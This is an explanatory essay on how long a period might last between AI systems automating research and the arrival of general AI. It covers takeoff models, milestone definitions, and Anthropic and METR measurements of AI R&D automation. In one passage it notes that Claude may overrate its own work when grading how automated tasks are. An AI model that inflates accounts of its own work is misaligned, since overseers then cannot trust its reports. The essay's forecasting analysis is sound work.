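# How Long a Science-First Period Would Last Before Automated AI Research Yields General AI

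## What a science-first period is and why its length is in question

A science-first period is the time between the automation of scientific research and the arrival of general AI, if they come in that order. General AI means AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work. During the period, AI systems could do research without human researchers, but people would still be better at much other intellectual work. The period's length matters because it determines how long people could use automated science, for medicine or AI safety research, before they have to deal with systems that match them at almost everything.

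The definition of a science-first period doesn't specify how long it lasts. The main reason to expect a short one is that machine learning is itself a science. AI systems that can do research in chemistry or mathematics can probably also do machine-learning research, which produces better AI. Automated science might therefore lead to general AI within a few years or even months, which would end the period.

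### A world with automated research but no general AI

In a scenario set a few years from now, a large AI developer's AI systems work overnight to improve its training method. They read the previous day's experimental results, propose several hundred changes, write the code for each, test them on the company's chips and keep the four that help. No human researcher takes part, and adding one would not improve the result. Other copies of the same systems prove theorems and look for security flaws. But people still negotiate with suppliers, settle staff disputes and judge which products customers will want in two years, because the systems do these things worse than an experienced person.

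The two sorts of work differ in how easy they are to check. A test usually shows fairly soon whether a change to a training algorithm lowers the cost of training, but it may take years to discover that a negotiating position was bad. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this difference by separating narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which matters for the wider economy. They call this separation a strong simplification. A system good at improving algorithms would plausibly be good at much of mathematics and coding too, and its skill could eventually extend to work that is harder to verify. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also say that AI systems could become superhuman at mathematics or cyber operations long before they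 are superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

### The argument for a short period

The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems automate science before general AI arrives.
2. Machine learning is among the sciences they automate.
3. Automated machine-learning research speeds up AI progress.
4. That progress leads to general AI.

Together they imply a shorter period than if human researchers continued at their present pace, but they don't determine its length. Someone could accept all four and still expect the period to last fifteen years, because they think general AI is far off or the speed-up is small.

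Chan and colleagues give several reasons why AI research may be automated before most other work. It is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a major competitive edge, and AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. These are good reasons to expect automated AI research early, but weaker reasons to expect the same of science as a whole, since Chan and colleagues note that advances in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the physical world. The claim that science comes first is therefore most secure for AI research, the field whose automation could end the period early. Testing the claim requires choosing the period's start and end points and checking what AI systems could do by late 2026. If automated research and general AI arrived together, the period's length would be zero.

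The premise that machine learning is among the automated sciences looks the safest of the four. An estimate can make it true by definition, by starting the clock only when AI systems do all the work of AI research at a developer. It is then uncertain whether that moment comes before general AI. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI agents might help with only some parts of research, for instance because they lack "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Human labour would then remain a bottleneck. How an estimate treats this case also depends on when it starts the clock.

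The argument for a speed-up starts with the size of the automated workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an effective workforce of 20 million, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands of researchers whom frontier companies employ. The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do, but it might need far more at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a case in which a system has to "think" for thousands of seconds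 to match one second of an expert's thought, so that 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Even a very large workforce would also have to share a limited number of chips for experiments. Two steps of the estimate therefore deal with the size of the initial speed-up when computing power is limited and whether that speed-up then grows or fades.

The premise most open to doubt is that faster progress leads to general AI. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress can accelerate without broad capability accelerating too. This happens if each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds less to broad capability than the last, perhaps because data on the wider range of human work runs short. The developer in the example would then have AI researchers that kept getting cheaper and faster but were still poor negotiators, and the science-first period would continue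 despite very rapid progress in algorithms. Testing the premise requires measuring how far research ability is from general ability.

### From Good's machine to Karnofsky's PASTA

The statistician I. J. Good described the feedback at the heart of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues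 dispute Good's "unquestionably" because new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or some other input may hold the process back.

Good's account allows no science-first period, because his machine already surpasses people at every intellectual task before the intelligence explosion begins. Its skill at designing machines is one part of that general ability.

Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) focused on PASTA, a process for automating scientific and technological advancement. PASTA could be one system or a collection of them, and it could transform the world without being general AI. Karnofsky also noted that PASTA could work on improving itself.

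Karnofsky later named full automation as the weakest point of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”* he granted that automating 99% of research might have far less effect than automating all of it, since the last 1% could hold up everything else. AI systems might be unable to run the experiments they propose, or might have to wait a long time for the results. He replied that automating a fairly small set of activities would be enough, and suggested computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. AI research involves an even smaller set. Its experiments run on computers, and Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can use an improved AI system for the next round of research almost at once, whereas better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. Karnofsky's objection still partly applies, because AI experiments depend on the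 supply of computers.

### Where AI progress comes from

AI developers improve their systems by using more computing power, or "compute", and by writing better software. They get more compute by spending more on chips or by using better ones. Forethought gives GPT-3 as an example of the gains from compute. It was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could write working code and hold a coherent conversation, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent.

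Developers use compute in several ways, and the differences affect the estimate. Training compute produces a model. Experiment compute tests ideas, for instance by training many small models to see which of two methods works better. Inference compute runs existing models, including any that act as automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. If AI systems replaced every human researcher at such a company tomorrow, they would have the same chips to work with.

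Software here means nearly everything except the hardware: the model's structure, the algorithm that trains it, the data, the fine-tuning, and the surrounding programs that let a model use tools. Software progress is the gain in AI ability from improving these while compute stays the same. Some of it lets a developer reach an existing level of performance with less compute, and some produces abilities that earlier systems lacked. The two overlap, since a developer who can train the same model with half the compute can put the rest toward a better one.

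Effective compute puts chips and software on one scale by multiplying the compute used to train a model by the efficiency of its algorithms. A developer with twice the compute and algorithms three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. In a report summary hosted by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson illustrates the idea by saying that one FLOP (a single arithmetic operation) spent on training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Forecasters still use the unit. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that specifies how much effective compute a developer would need to reach a given level of coding ability.

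Nobody knows the rate of software progress precisely. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast training efficiency improves. One is threefold a year for pretraining alone, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Two others cover the whole training process and are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. A thousandfold gain would take a little over six years at the slowest of these rates and three years at the fastest.

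Multiplying software by compute also ignores that the gains from software partly depend on compute. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training compute is high and fairly small ones when it is low. Past software progress happened while compute was growing fast, and it might have been slower on a fixed stock of chips. If so, an estimate that assumes the past rate will continue would make the science-first period look too short.

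### Distance divided by pace

The length of the period follows from a relation that anyone who has planned a car journey knows:

**length = distance ÷ pace**

Distance is the progress needed to get from automated AI research to general AI, counted in years of AI progress at the recent pace. Pace is how many times faster than that AI progress runs during the period. For example:

Distance: 4 years of progress at the recent pace. Pace: 4 times the recent one.
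Length: 4 ÷ 4 = 1 year.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) gives an early estimate of this form. It covers a wider interval, from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could perform all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would require a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, and he simulated an economic model to estimate how long that increase would take. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports the result as about three years, which implies that effective compute would grow about twentyfold a year on average. Davidson's interval starts well before research is fully automated, so his three years are not an estimate of the science-first period, but the same method can be used to estimate it.

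The simple division has two problems. One is that the pace may change during the period. Suppose AI progress covers the first half of the four-year distance at 4 times the recent pace, which takes six months. If the pace then doubles, the second half takes three months and the whole period lasts nine months. If the pace halves instead, the second half takes a year and the whole period lasts eighteen months.

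The other difficulty is that automated research speeds up software progress but not growth in the supply of chips. Suppose software efficiency and training compute have each been tripling every year, so that effective compute has grown ninefold a year. If automation then makes software progress 4 times as fast and compute keeps growing at the same rate, effective compute will double 2.5 times as often as before, and the four-year distance will take about nineteen months to cover. Dividing that distance by the software speed-up alone gives twelve months, and an estimate made this way will be too short unless software accounted for all the recent progress.

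Estimating the length of the period therefore starts with choosing the milestones that open and close it. The next steps are to estimate the distance between them and the initial speed-up from automated research on limited compute, then judge whether that speed-up would grow or fade as the easier improvements run out. The result is a length in months or years that can be compared with the time safety work would need.

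## Choosing the start and end points, and where AI systems stood in late 2026

Two forecasters can agree on the date of every future advance in AI and still disagree by years about the length of the science-first period, because "the automation of scientific research" and "general AI" could each mean several different milestones. Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post about a computer model of AI progress, cites a 2023 survey that asked AI academics about two milestones with nearly the same meaning. The median answer was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable.

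### Milestones that could start the clock

The earliest plausible start is the automation of one field. Mathematics is a natural choice because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check any proof written in a formal language. But the argument for a short period depends on AI systems improving AI, and a system that proves theorems may be bad at choosing which training experiment to run. A period measured from the automation of mathematics could therefore last for years before the feedback that might shorten it begins.

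For AI research itself, the AI Futures Project separates coding from research taste, which includes setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build general AI, while people there still decide what the code is for. The test is a thought experiment in which a present-day company loses its human coders and uses 5% of its computing power to run the system instead. The system qualifies if the company then works as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

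The Superhuman AI Researcher takes over those decisions too, and makes every human researcher at the company obsolete. It has to meet the Automated Coder test and have research taste as good as the company would have if all its researchers were as skilled as the best one. Despite its name, it only has to match the best researcher. The AI Futures Project allows it 1% of the company's compute for the research taste requirement, less than for coding, because people currently spend more labour on coding than on choosing experiments.

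The wait between these two milestones could be short or long, depending on how much automated coding speeds up research when experiment compute is scarce, how good the Automated Coder's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. An estimate that starts the science-first period at the Automated Coder includes this wait, even though human judgement still limits research during it.

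Forethought calls its milestone ASARA, short for "AI systems for AI R&D automation". In its calculations, ASARA is equivalent to replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times faster. A company with 1,000 researchers would have as much research labour as 900,000 people could supply. ASARA is demanding about the amount of labour, while the Superhuman AI Researcher is demanding about its quality. Forethought's very slow AI system, which needs 10 million copies to match a few thousand people, could replace every researcher at a company and still fall far short of ASARA. The AI Futures Project also used to require 30 times the number and 30 times the speed for its Superhuman AI Researcher, but it dropped both conditions in its December 2025 model, so forecasts from before and after the change use the same name for different starting points.

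All these milestones require AI systems to do the whole of a job, and the last few per cent may take much longer than the rest. Karnofsky had this worry about automating 99% of research. It has a simple mathematical form in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a 2026 note that Thomas Kwa wrote for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa assumes that AI systems do their share of the tasks so fast that only the human share takes any time. If *f* is the share that AI systems can do, the research staff get through their work faster by a factor of:

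**1 ÷ (1 − f)**

The factor is 2 when AI systems can do half the tasks, 100 when they can do 99% and 1,000 when they can do 99.9%. In Kwa's model, the share of tasks they can do approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a period measured from full automation would never begin.

Kwa uses 99% as his milestone instead. The threshold matters because in his model each further gain in ability automates only a fixed fraction of the remaining work. Under one set of assumptions within his range, effective compute must grow about eightfold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%, and 130-fold to raise it from 99% to 99.9%. The 130-fold increase is nearly two years of growth at the rates he assumes for early 2026, although research would be running much faster by then. Anything AI systems achieve during that time falls outside the science-first period, so a strict starting point can make the period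 look short even when the whole transition is long.

The latest start point is the automation of every science, including laboratory work. AI research needs only software and computers, but automating biology or materials science also requires equipment that handles physical samples, which someone has to design, build and install. Many experiments are also slow. Faster thinking would not shorten a study of ageing in mice, for example, because the mice still need time to age. AI systems could supervise slow experiments as well as people do, so slowness does not prevent automation, but it delays the results from which the systems would learn to do laboratory work.

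On this reasoning, laboratory science could easily lag machine learning by years, though the length of the lag is a guess. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks it could be shorter. He accepts that hardware research and production have longer lead times than software research, but thinks a year might be enough for automating the hardware work to make a substantial difference.

### Milestones that could end the period

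The AI Futures Project calls general AI "TED-AI" (Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI) and defines it by the same standard, matching the best human experts at almost all intellectual work. The test, again hypothetical, is whether the system could fully automate 95% of today's remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Because there might not be enough chips to do all of these jobs at once, the system only has to be able to do any 10% of them at a time, using half of the country's AI computing power.

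The test does not quite match the definition. Most remote workers are not top experts, so a system could do 95% of their jobs and still be worse than the best people in many of them. The test also ignores the other 5% of jobs, which may be the ones where human judgement matters most.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a different standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It requires artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This standard is lower than TED-AI's in one respect, because a 90th-percentile professional is less skilled than a top expert, but the word "every" probably makes it harder to meet. If AI systems surpassed nearly all professionals except those who negotiate with suppliers,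 they could pass the 95% test but fail the institute's, and that one occupation could prolong the science-first period by years. The institute's forecasting question also depends on most of its panel agreeing that AGI exists, which could add a further delay.

### One forecast, three lengths

Suppose someone forecasts that AI systems will automate mathematics at the start of 2027 and that the first Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive at the start of 2029. TED-AI follows at the start of 2030. Laboratory science holds out until the start of 2033, and the last of the non-physical occupations until the start of 2034. These dates are only an illustration, but they give very different lengths depending on which two of them mark the period:

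| Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (2027) | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation (2034) | 7 years |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (2029) | TED-AI (2030) | 1 year |
| All sciences, including laboratory work (2033) | TED-AI (2030) | −3 years |

A negative length means general AI arrives first and no science-first period occurs. All three answers are correct for the same forecast. In the seven-year answer, AI systems could not do AI research alone for the first two years, and for the last four they would already match top experts at virtually all cognitive work. Someone who saw only the seven-year figure might wrongly conclude that safety researchers would have plenty of time to use automated help.

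The Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI are the most useful start and end points. The first is when AI systems can improve AI without waiting for people, which is why the period might be short. The second fits the usual meaning of general AI and does not depend on a single occupation. Both appear in the same model, so readers can compare their dates without reconciling different definitions.

ASARA is a reasonable alternative start, and it suits calculations of the initial speed-up because it specifies the amount of labour. But a developer could stop needing human researchers well before it had 900 times their labour, and an estimate that starts at ASARA would omit the time in between. Estimating how long automated medical research would be available before general AI requires the laboratory start instead, and the result could be negative, meaning that general AI arrives first.

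### Whether the period had begun by November 2026

If the period starts with the Superhuman AI Researcher, it had not begun by November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were using AI systems for a large part of their research, but people still directed the work.

A science-first period defined to start with mathematics was closer to beginning. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, so those proofs are unlikely to be faulty. OpenAI acknowledged that the remaining results could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Checking a proof also does not establish whether the theorem was worth proving, and the number of finished manuscripts does not show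 how often the model failed. The manuscripts are strong evidence that AI systems can produce mathematics in bulk, but weaker evidence that the field could do without mathematicians, who also choose the questions and decide which answers matter.

No single number shows whether an AI developer still needs its human researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and recommends combining them. Some come from experiments and surveys, and others from company records such as headcount, the division of compute between activities, and the list of actions that AI systems may take without human approval. A change in any one measure could have a cause other than automation. Headcount might fall because a company is short of money, for example, but a fall would be stronger evidence of automation if AI systems had also gained permission to launch large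 training runs.

The measure closest to a test for the start of the period compares three teams on the same research tasks: people alone, AI systems alone, and people working with AI systems. If the mixed team does no better than the AI systems alone, people have stopped contributing, at least on those tasks. Chan and colleagues rate such trials as only moderately feasible, because skilled participants are expensive and the results depend on how good they are. The choice of tasks also matters, since long, vague problems favour collaboration and well-defined ones favour AI systems working alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that the 14 measures have no clear threshold for when automation is excessive. They also lack one for when it is complete.

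Benchmarks are easier to run, and they showed fast progress. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, so it could no longer distinguish between good systems. Chan and colleagues warn that scores like these can show that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is. Real research has vaguer goals than benchmark tasks, takes longer and involves coordination between projects, and some benchmark problems may have leaked into the models' training data. Most of the benchmarks also test software engineering, so they are better evidence about the Automated Coder than about the Superhuman AI Researcher. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026,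 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested more of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. We would expect these results from systems near the Automated Coder and well short of the Superhuman AI Researcher. But two case studies cannot establish how often agents fail, and people who have already answered a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Anthropic and OpenAI also had stronger models by the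 autumn.

On 6 September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. An intern in this sense does not mark the start of the period. OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher is March 2028.

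#### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of its own research AI does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI identifies a problem, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use with no human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

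*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI systems carried out the tasks, and separate copies of Claude graded how automated each task was.

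Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists weaknesses that Anthropic admits in its measurement. AI developers have no standard method for such measurements, and an AI system may be a poor judge of AI work. If Claude overrates its own work, the 26% is too high, although the rise since February could still be real if the bias stayed constant. Epoch AI has separately rated more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5, but it calls its list a first attempt and based it on a literature review and brainstorming.

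The index is also hard to extrapolate because it counts tasks that cross a threshold. If most of the work is already at AL3, a modest improvement in Claude could move many tasks to AL4 at once, and the score would jump without a comparable fall in Anthropic's need for researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's research is plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Near-full automation would require much of the work to move from AL4 to AL5, and Claude had not yet reached AL5 on any work in the index.

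The need for human supervision was already slowing AI agents down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that its AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A company that no longer needed human researchers would not have had these waits.

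#### METR's findings at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data, results from unreleased models and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

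Staff told METR that the doubling of the pace came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion as saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

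Kwa's formula supports this account. If AI systems did 26% of the work with no human effort and nobody used AI for anything else, the staff would get through their work only 1.35 times as fast. A shortage of chips for experiments would reduce the effect on progress further. If AI did cause most of a doubling, much of the gain probably came from tasks that people and AI systems did together.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic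 staff survey for its sample size, framing and the granularity of its questions.

These sources agree that the period had not begun, but that conclusion is less certain than their agreement suggests. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how close the company was to autonomous research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way.

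Outsiders may therefore not learn that the period has begun until some time later. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October without releasing them. A developer whose newest model could replace its researchers might use it internally for months before anyone else could test it. An estimate based on public evidence could then date the start of the period months too late, which would be a serious error if the period lasts only a year.

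## Measuring the distance from research ability to general ability

An AI system that could do all of a researcher's work might already be able to do almost every other job, which would put the distance to general AI close to zero. Or it might need years of further progress before it could handle other tasks, such as a difficult negotiation. Nobody can measure the distance directly, because no AI system has automated AI research yet. The available evidence is job descriptions, economic models, benchmark scores and forecasters' judgement.

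### The case for no distance

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* predicts that AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it fully takes over research. Most of a researcher's tasks require other abilities besides abstract reasoning, which AI models do well. These include agency (pursuing a long project without being told each step), multimodality (handling images and other material besides text), and long-context coherence (keeping track of everything relevant over a long piece of work). A system with all of these abilities could also do the work of estate agents and IT staff.

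Epoch AI examined 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, an American survey of occupations. It judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them, such as writing grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. It also had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations and found that much of the work required physical manipulation or advanced agency.

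Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, though. Several of the tasks that failed the test involve toxic materials, tissue samples or laboratory equipment, which AI researchers don't need. The list is good evidence that laboratory science will be hard to automate, but for AI research the argument has to rest on agency and coherence, which someone planning months of experiments certainly needs.

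Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, accept that AI research needs broad abilities that would transfer to other fields. They still expect AI companies to automate it early, because the companies have strong incentives to do so, can easily get the data, and need mainly cognitive skills for the work. They add that coding has been one of the jobs most exposed to automation so far. If they are right, the distance would be short but not zero, because developers would train AI systems intensively for research first, and other jobs would follow once someone trained the systems for those too.

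The essay also doesn't show that the distance from research ability to general ability is zero, because it compares research mostly with routine jobs, while general AI has to match top experts. Epoch AI itself expects a long period in which AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

### A model in which research ability improves alone

Cunningham and colleagues show how the distance could be long. They draw their model of narrow and broad capability as a diagram in which each arrow means that one thing is an input to the next. Two chains of arrows start from algorithmic efficiency, which they write as A:

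- algorithmic efficiency (A) → narrow capability (C₁) → new algorithmic improvements (Ȧ) → algorithmic efficiency (A)
- algorithmic efficiency (A) → broad capability (C₂) → economic output (Y)

The upper chain is the feedback loop that could make the science-first period short. The lower chain ends at economic output, so a shortage of broad capability doesn't slow the loop. Another arrow goes directly from A to its rate of change, Ȧ, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find.

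The strength of each arrow is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. If ε(C₁,A) is 0.5, for example, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises narrow capability by 0.5%. Algorithmic progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if:

**ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C₁) × ε(C₁,A) > 1**

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries, and the product is the strength of the loop through narrow capability. Broad capability doesn't appear. For broad capability to accelerate as well, the sum needs one more term:

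**ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C₁) × ε(C₁,A) + s > 1**

Here s is the "superelasticity", d log ε(C₂,A) ÷ d log A. It measures how the effect of algorithms on broad capability changes as algorithms improve. If s is zero, a 1% gain in efficiency always adds the same percentage to broad capability, and the two kinds of capability accelerate together. If s is negative, each further 1% gain adds a smaller percentage than the one before.

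Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2 and s is −0.3. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 15%, but a given percentage gain in efficiency adds about 19% less to broad capability than before. The growth rate of broad capability therefore drops by about 7% with each doubling, even though algorithmic progress is accelerating. If s stayed at −0.3 permanently, even unlimited algorithmic progress would raise broad capability by only a limited amount. If general AI lay beyond that limit, better algorithms alone would never end the science-first period.

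A negative s is plausible because work that is slow to check gives a system less to learn from. A system that negotiates with suppliers might see a few dozen outcomes a year, and it would never learn whether holding out would have got a lower price. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that existing methods could be enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms but not at work that is slow to check. They note that computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

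Their own reading of the data partly supports the opposite view. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, and judge from this calibration that the superelasticity is near zero. But a benchmark needs answers that someone can mark, so the index probably underrepresents the kind of work for which s would be negative.

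### Growth spurts

Progress can also be uneven within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which overall efficiency depends on two algorithms and AI helps to improve only one of them. If a developer needs both processes and their computing costs add up, then:

**1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂**

A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI doesn't help with, and A₂ that of the process it does. Suppose each process initially accounts for 50 of the 100 units of compute that a developer needs to train a model. The table shows what happens as AI improves the second one:

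| Improvement in the second process | Total cost | Overall gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1× |
| 10-fold | 55 | 1.8× |
| 100-fold | 50.5 | 1.98× |
| Unlimited | 50 | 2× |

The first tenfold improvement in one process nearly doubles overall efficiency, but the next adds only 9%. Progress looks explosive and then stalls, so Cunningham and colleagues call it a growth spurt. Progress resumes only when AI starts to improve the other process too. Kwa's formula for partly automated research has the same form, with the human share of the work in place of the process that AI hasn't improved.

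A spurt can also end because an algorithm approaches a natural limit. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already use it at 50% efficiency, research can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as in running existing models more efficiently, and less with new model architectures, where results are harder to verify.

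By definition, automated AI research requires AI systems to do all the work, including the parts that are hard to verify. But they could still be much faster at some parts than at others. A developer that had just automated its research might therefore make rapid gains for a few months, and anyone who assumed this pace would continue would expect general AI too soon.

### How narrow progress could become broad

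Skill at research may transfer to other domains. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI system extremely good at AI research would not have to become much more capable to generalise to all domains, especially if its training environments were designed to teach general skills. Automated researchers could also build those environments, for example by writing thousands of simulated companies in which an AI system has to manage staff and suppliers. But the simulated suppliers might not behave like real ones, and the automated researchers would need real outcomes to find out.

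Another possibility is sample-efficient learning, which means learning a task from few examples. A new purchasing manager can become competent after a few dozen deals, while a current AI system might need data on many thousands. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as the manager would make the shortage of data matter much less. Finding such an algorithm is itself AI research, so AI systems that were skilled mainly at AI research could discover how to make AI broadly capable.

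Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) relies on this possibility. It answers the objection that automating the economy would require records of millions of attempts at every job, which would take years or decades to collect. The paper accepts that this would be a serious obstacle for today's data-hungry algorithms, but predicts that automated research will replace them first. Data bottlenecks would still slow the process down, as acknowledged in the paper's full title.

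Daniel Kokotajlo takes a similar view in a post for the AI Futures Project. He considers data efficiency and continual learning (the ability to keep learning while at work) the two most plausible limitations of current AI, and he wouldn't be surprised if progress so far had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level in either. But he doubts that AI must overcome them before it can speed up AI research. A developer might compensate by learning from all its deployed agents at once and regularly updating the model, and he expects the missing advances to come soon after research accelerates. On this view, the science-first period would begin with AI systems that learn less efficiently than people, and much of the remaining work toward general AI would be finding better learning algorithms.

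#### Data as a limit

The argument that data will hold AI back starts from the claim that a large part of the progress forecasters credit to algorithms came from better data. Millidge (2025) makes this claim in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and adds that few purely algorithmic improvements have had a massive effect. He bases both claims on his experience in the field and says he offers no detailed evidence for them. He argues that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of counting everything except compute as algorithmic.

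Other sources partly agree. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the term "algorithmic progress" as probably a misnomer, since software progress comes from better data as well as better algorithms. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* summarises a comparison of data and model improvements between 2019 and 2025 that reached the conclusion in its title. The comparison was fairly small and covered only pretraining, so it may not apply to the later training stages in which models learn to use tools and carry out long tasks.

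If Millidge is right, the effect on breadth depends on where the data comes from. AI systems can write millions of mathematics problems and check the answers by computer, so automated research could produce this kind of data faster. But records of how experienced managers settle staff disputes have to come from workplaces, and the outcomes take months to appear no matter how fast the researchers think. Software progress would then continue at its recent rate in mathematics and coding but slow elsewhere.

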